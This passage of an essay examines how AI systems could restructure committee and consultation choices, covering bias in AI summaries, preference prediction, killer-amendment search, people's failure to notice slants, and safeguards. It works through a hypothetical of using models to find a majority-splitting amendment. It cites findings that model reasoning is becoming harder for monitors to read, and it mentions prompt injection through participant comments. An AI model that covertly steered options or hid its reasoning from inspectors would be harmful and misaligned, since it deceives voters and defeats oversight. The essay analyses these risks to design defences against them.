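Fish and colleagues suggest a check that would combine the first and third rows. After the model produces its slate, participants would also vote on statements that other participants wrote. If a large enough group preferred one of those, the organisers would reject the slate.

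### Tilts in what the systems write

Summaries tend to lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models on ten public questions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of them and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. A program trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion.

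Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale, and was about 0.02 for how AI changes people's lives. Most models also scored lower on opinions that a statistical test had picked out as unusual, although these came mostly from people outside the self-described minority. Between randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, the gap almost disappeared. The scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in every model.

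The Habermas Machine did not lose minority views as these summaries did. It worked with about five people at a time and let them object to a draft, while the summaries covered a thousand opinions and gave nobody a chance to object. The loss of minority views therefore seems to depend on the system's design.

Spangher and colleagues measured political tilt in five models by giving them the text of real proposed regulations from 558 US rulemakings, asking how each rule should change, and comparing the answers with the public's comments. When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether they took the same side. Four of the five models agreed most often with commenters from government bodies, and the fifth with industry. Four of the five agreed least often with trade unions. GPT-4o mini sided with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%.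 Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, but the models sided with unions even less often than those commenters did.

The models also rarely recommended dropping a proposal. Outright opposition made up 5% of their points, compared with 30% of the points in human comments. 86% of GPT-5 mini's points asked for modifications, about twice the human share. This bias matters for anyone who uses a model to list the choices before a committee, because the status quo is always one of those choices and a list made up only of amendments leaves it out.

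Switching to another model may not help much, because the models made similar mistakes. Their points were spread over 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while human commenters concentrated on 46%. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched anything a human commenter had said. People cited their own experience and specific evidence more often, while the models made more general points about procedure. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later ones may do better.

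Changing the prompt had a mixed effect. When Spangher and colleagues told the models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as industry representatives or campaigners, GPT-4o mini covered 54% of the human claims instead of 27%, mainly because it wrote many more claims. Its agreement with unions rose only from 38% to 43%, and GPT-5's fell from 61% to 56%. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore easily change how many concerns are listed, but may find it harder to remove a bias. Boehmer and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's individual answers can depend heavily on how the user words a request.

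AI-written options can be at least as representative as the ones people already get. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared AI-written statements with Swiss parties' press releases on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. The AI-written statements generally captured more of the variety of opinion within each party, but the advantage was uneven across the political spectrum. Simulated lawmakers built from legislative records rated the statements, so real lawmakers might disagree with the ratings.

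### The same abilities with a different goal

Generative social choice and the Habermas Machine both predict what people will prefer and write options to suit those predictions. A heresthetician needs the same two abilities. This comparison is an inference, not a finding of the studies, but the library committee example shows that little would have to change for a heresthetician to use such a system.

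Dov needed an amendment that would pass and then make the amended plan fail. He could use a discriminative query to estimate how each member would rate the original plan, the amended plan and a closed library, and a generative query to draft amendments until one met both conditions. Fish and colleagues told their model to find statements that large groups would like. Dov would only have to replace that instruction with his own.

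Prediction errors would limit Dov. Given two statements that the same person had rated differently, Fish and colleagues' model put them in the right order about 87% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would correctly predict how all five committee members ranked two options only about half the time. Dov needs two such comparisons for each member, and the chance of getting all ten right is about one in four. He doesn't need all ten, though, because a mistake about one member matters only if it changes which side has the majority. Levine and Plott steered their flying club with only a rough idea of the other members' preferences.

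## Whether AI could restructure choices at scale unnoticed

To do in thousands of committees what Dov did in one, an AI system, or the person using it, would need five things:

- a good idea of how the voters rank the outcomes
- an issue or package that splits the majority
- a way to get that issue or package onto the menu
- no rival who can restructure the choice back
- voters who don't notice until it is too late

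No published experiment appears to have tested all five requirements together, or even whether an AI system can change a vote by adding an issue dimension. The strength of the evidence varies by requirement. Computers can search through packages very quickly, but models are still poor at predicting what people think about unfamiliar subjects.

### Predicting what voters want

Models predict people's policy views best after long conversations with them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to participants for 45 minutes about their lives and three policy topics, including the minimum wage. The language model GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and predicted how strongly that person would support three new proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. It correctly predicted whether people were for or against a proposal 82%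 of the time.

With only a few facts about each person, models do somewhat worse. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports a test on 267 Brazilians, who chose between pairs of policies from the two main programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six models on half of the participants, then used them to predict the other participants' choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. Four were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six also beat guessing when both policies came from the same candidate, so they had learned more than which side each person supported. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

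Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results with far more information. They built a *digital twin* of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions and telling it to answer as the person would. They then gave the participants and their twins the same 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury shopping, and compared their answers on 164 outcomes.

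| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 63% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 75% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 75% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average gap between the two answers, as a percentage of the scale, so even random answers score well. Correlation measures how well a model predicts who will give higher answers than others, with 1 being perfect. Twins built from the 500 answers had a slightly higher correlation than twins built from 14 demographic facts, but were no more accurate.

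An earlier test of the same twins had looked more impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that they were about 72% accurate, or 88% of what people score when they answer the same questions twice. But that test didn't measure how well a model would have done with demographic facts alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a similar warning about personality questionnaires, where models often get a low average error by staying close to the population's typical answers.

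Fulay and colleagues' model probably did well because the interviews had covered the topics of the proposals. Peng and colleagues tested the twins on many subjects that the original questions had not covered. A heresthetician who adds an issue usually faces the second, harder case, because people have not yet discussed the issue.

Models can also misjudge whole groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) based its simulated citizens on the survey records of real people who took part in a 2017 South Korean deliberation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side at the start, 57% wanted to finish the reactors. In the simulations, this share ranged from 29% to 89%.

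The effect of prediction errors depends on the size of the group and the margin. Suppose a model predicts each person's vote correctly 82% of the time and its errors are independent. If a committee of five splits 3–2, the model picks the correct winner only about 67% of the time. A killer amendment works only if the amendment passes and the amended bill then fails. If both votes are that close, the model will predict both outcomes correctly less than half the time. But if 100 people split 60–40, it picks the correct winner more than 90% of the time.

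Larger groups help less when the errors are not independent. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', and graduates' choices better than non-graduates'. If a model mispredicts conservatives in general, adding more of them to the electorate won't correct the error.

### Finding a package or an issue

If an agenda setter knows what voters want, finding the best package is easy. Three issues can be bundled in five ways: all together, all separately, or any one alone and the other two together. The number of ways rises very quickly as issues are added.

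| Issues | Ways to divide them into bundles |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 1,382,958,545 |
| 20 | about 52 trillion |

An ordinary computer can check all 115,975 ways of arranging ten issues into bundles almost instantly. Only 1,023 bundles are possible, so a program can work out once whether each would pass and then add up the results for every arrangement. Twenty issues are also manageable if preferences are separable. The program can find the best arrangement for every small set of issues and combine these into the best arrangement for larger sets, which takes a few billion simple steps instead of checking all 52 trillion arrangements.

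None of this requires AI. Jones and colleagues found their hostile bundles with an ordinary search. AI matters more for estimating the preferences that such a search needs as input, and for inventing issues that nobody has raised yet.

Inventing an issue is harder than packaging existing ones. A language model can easily draft a thousand amendments, and the user can test each one against predicted preferences, but many of those that pass will be false positives. Suppose ten of the thousand would split the majority. If 80% of these pass the test, along with 5% of the rest, about 58 amendments will pass, of which only eight would work. An amendment picked at random from the 58 would have about a one-in-seven chance of success. Drafting ten thousand amendments wouldn't improve those odds, because false positives would increase as fast as successes.

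Someone who knows the committee well could still use the 58 as a shortlist. In the near future, AI is therefore more likely to help an experienced politician choose an amendment than to replace the politician.

### Getting onto the menu

In some systems only an AI model can add an option, so whoever runs the model may have complete control over which options people can choose from. In a legislature, by contrast, a member has to propose an amendment and the chair has to allow it.

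In 2015 Roberto Calderoli, an Italian senator from the Northern League, tried to overwhelm this process with amendments. Matteo Renzi, the prime minister, wanted to replace the Senate with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. By the end of that summer, senators had already submitted 513,449 amendments to the reform, according to FIRSTonline's *Riforma Senato stampare tutti gli emendamenti costerebbe un milione*. The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015) reports that Calderoli submitted 82,730,460 more on 23 September. His software made them by changing a letter or a full stop in the same sentence. Printing each on its own sheet, as the rules required, would have taken 412 tonnes of paper.

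Calderoli later withdrew about 10 million of the amendments. On 29 September the Senate's speaker, Pietro Grasso, ruled more than 70 million inadmissible, leaving about 385,000 to examine, according to Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015). The Senate passed the reform two weeks later.

Calderoli's amendments were meant to cause delay, and they neither raised a new issue nor split a majority. He refused to show anyone the software, according to a press review in Blitz Quotidiano, but its output was obvious to everyone. A heresthetician needs only one amendment, which should look as ordinary as possible. One plausible amendment in each of a thousand town councils would be more worrying, because no single chair would see anything unusual.

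### Rivals with the same tools

A rival who can propose amendments can often undo the manoeuvre, as Farah, Gil and Hana repeatedly did to one another over road spending. AI would help the rival find such an amendment faster.

Voters could also use AI to protect themselves. With a good prediction of Ben's ranking, Ana would have known not to support Dov's amendment. If every member of a committee has such predictions, killer amendments should become less effective, as they did with Eckel and Holt's volunteers after a few meetings.

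In Ali and colleagues' model, a sole agenda setter can get her way even when voters look ahead perfectly, so better predictions would not protect voters from such a setter. The main protection is someone else's right to propose an alternative. Ali and colleagues also cite research showing that interest groups give more campaign money to American legislators who have authority over procedure. Control of an AI option generator could become similarly valuable.

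Public consultations are especially vulnerable to having their choices restructured, because residents may have no way to add an option. But many consultations only advise officials, so a steered result may have limited effect.

### Whether people would notice

No published experiment appears to have measured how many voters notice when someone slants an AI-written list of options. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on AI writing suggestions, which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. A total of 2,582 people wrote about public questions while an AI assistant offered biased ways to complete their text. The questions included whether to abolish the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

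Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants' writing, and the attitudes they reported afterwards, moved towards the position of a biased AI autocomplete assistant. Most participants were unaware of the bias, and telling people about it before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

These experiments changed people's attitudes, so the effect was at least partly persuasion. They suggest that voters could easily miss a slant in what an AI system offers them, but they don't show that a slanted set of options can change a result while voters' preferences stay the same.

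*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one reason people might not notice. Researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of themselves writing with an opinionated AI assistant. The writers had moved from remembering their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's. People who receive an AI-written list of options may similarly judge those options without asking what is missing.

People who notice such changes may accept them anyway. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and had 11,091 others read them. AI help changed how the writers came across, for example by making them seem more opinionated and more competent. The writers disliked many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after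 learning about them.

Losers who accept a decision as fair are also less likely to investigate it. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, all participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored other people's experiences and predicted views rated the process as more legitimate than those who hadn't. This is welcome if the process was fair, but showing people similar material could make them more willing to accept a steered decision.

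Studies of AI persuasion keep the options fixed, so we cannot learn from them whether changing the options works. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people rate a belief from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model that argues for one side, and then rate it again. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that people changed their ratings of the same options after talking to manipulative AI agents.

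Specialists might catch what voters miss, for instance by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one of the institute's examples, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve problems of about six minutes this way. An inspector could therefore read all the written reasoning behind an amendment and find nothing about the votes it would split, although the finding doesn't show that any model has hidden such a plan.

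### Deliberate steering and unintended tilts

A model can slant a set of options without anyone intending it. In *Stance Drift* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 write arguments for people with different starting opinions. For someone who agreed that the use of AI should be abandoned, the model wrote an argument that AI "should not be abandoned" but should be used carefully. One example doesn't show how common such reversals are. But if a council's system made the same change while summarising residents' comments, the option of abandoning AI could disappear from the ballot without anyone deciding to remove it.

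Users may not reward companies for fixing such distortions. When Röttger and colleagues used their data to train a system that reduced the distortions writers had objected to, users became less willing to accept its text.

An unintended bias should recur in many places, regardless of who benefits, which is how Spangher and colleagues could detect the models' bias against trade unions. Deliberate steering is likely to vary between committees, because an amendment that splits one majority may unite another, so it is harder to find by looking for an average bias.

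A tilt in the options a model offers is less likely than a deliberate search to find the exact package that reverses a majority. But the tilt can still do more total harm, because a widely used model could leave the same kind of option out of thousands of menus.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also examines *prompt injection*, in which a participant writes a comment that works as an instruction to the model. Such a comment can make the system amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus it reports. An honest organiser could therefore publish a menu of options that one participant had steered.

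### When restructuring is wrong

Raising a neglected issue can be a public service, and changing the result doesn't by itself make it wrong. Powell openly made Congress decide whether federal money should pay for segregated schools, for a cause he believed in. An AI system might point out that a housing plan ignored wheelchair users. If the resulting amendment split the plan's supporters, the council would still know more about what it was choosing.

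Existing definitions of AI manipulation mostly miss heresthetics. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Dov did neither, and a model that drafted his amendment truthfully wouldn't either. A European Union proposal that the paper quotes may have the same gap, because it covers techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and everyone on the library committee understood the two options in each vote.

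Many philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that this depends on what must be hidden: the intended result, the way the influence works, or the fact that an AI produced it. Dov proposed his amendment in public but didn't say why he chose it. If a rule had required him only to disclose AI use, he could have announced that a model wrote the amendment and still kept his purpose secret.

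Klenk prefers an "indifference" test, under which people manipulate others when they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the others good reasons. The same amendment can therefore be honest or manipulative, depending on why a member proposes it. Ana would pass the test if she proposed volunteers because she wanted residents to help run the library, while Dov would fail if he had been ready to propose anything that split the majority.

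Intent is hard to prove, however, especially when politicians have mixed motives or a model writes for someone else. Whether others could respond is easier to check and matters more to the outcome. If Carla could have forced a direct vote between the original plan and a closed library, Dov's motives would hardly have mattered. Secrecy does the most damage when it prevents a response, because residents can't demand the return of a popular option if they don't know that the organiser deleted it.

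### Safeguards

Organisers can make steering easier to detect by publishing the prompts they give the model and the options they reject. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, prints its prompts word for word. One tells the model to look for a position "held passionately by a substantial minority or slim majority" instead of one in the middle of the group. Readers could not have learned this from the finished statement alone.

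A published prompt doesn't show how many times the organiser ran it. Models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so an organiser can keep trying until a convenient menu appears. A menu that comes up in 5% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 runs. An auditor can repeat the runs and see whether the published menu is unusual. Requiring organisers to announce the model, the prompt and the number of runs in advance would be better still.

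Repeated runs can't reveal a bias that is present in every run. Organisers can look for one by having independent generators, preferably using models from different companies, write menus from the same comments. But models often share biases, so a menu written by residents is a better comparison.

Automated judges could help with these comparisons, but they are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared its scoring program's ranking of five models, based on their summaries, with human raters' ranking. The correlation between the two was 0.70 overall but only 0.60 for how well the summaries represented people's views, and five models are too few for a precise estimate.

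All these checks require someone to look for steering, and a small town council may not have time. Voting rules can help even if nobody detects the steering. Single-subject rules and the right to demand separate votes both restrict hostile bundles, though they have drawbacks. Neither would have stopped Dov, who added only one closely related issue.

Open amendment lets anyone restore a missing option, but it also lets people like Dov and Calderoli exploit the process. The Italian Senate has since introduced an AI system to help its staff manage amendments, including large sets that differ by only a few words, according to IPU's *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*. Grouping near-copies makes a flood of amendments less effective, but it doesn't guard against a single well-chosen one.

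A narrower rule would protect a popular bill from a killer amendment by automatically giving the original its own vote against the status quo if the amended version failed. On the library committee, the original plan would then have passed 3–2. Dov and Edith could foresee this and vote for the amended plan because they prefer volunteers to paid staff, but the library would open on Sundays either way.
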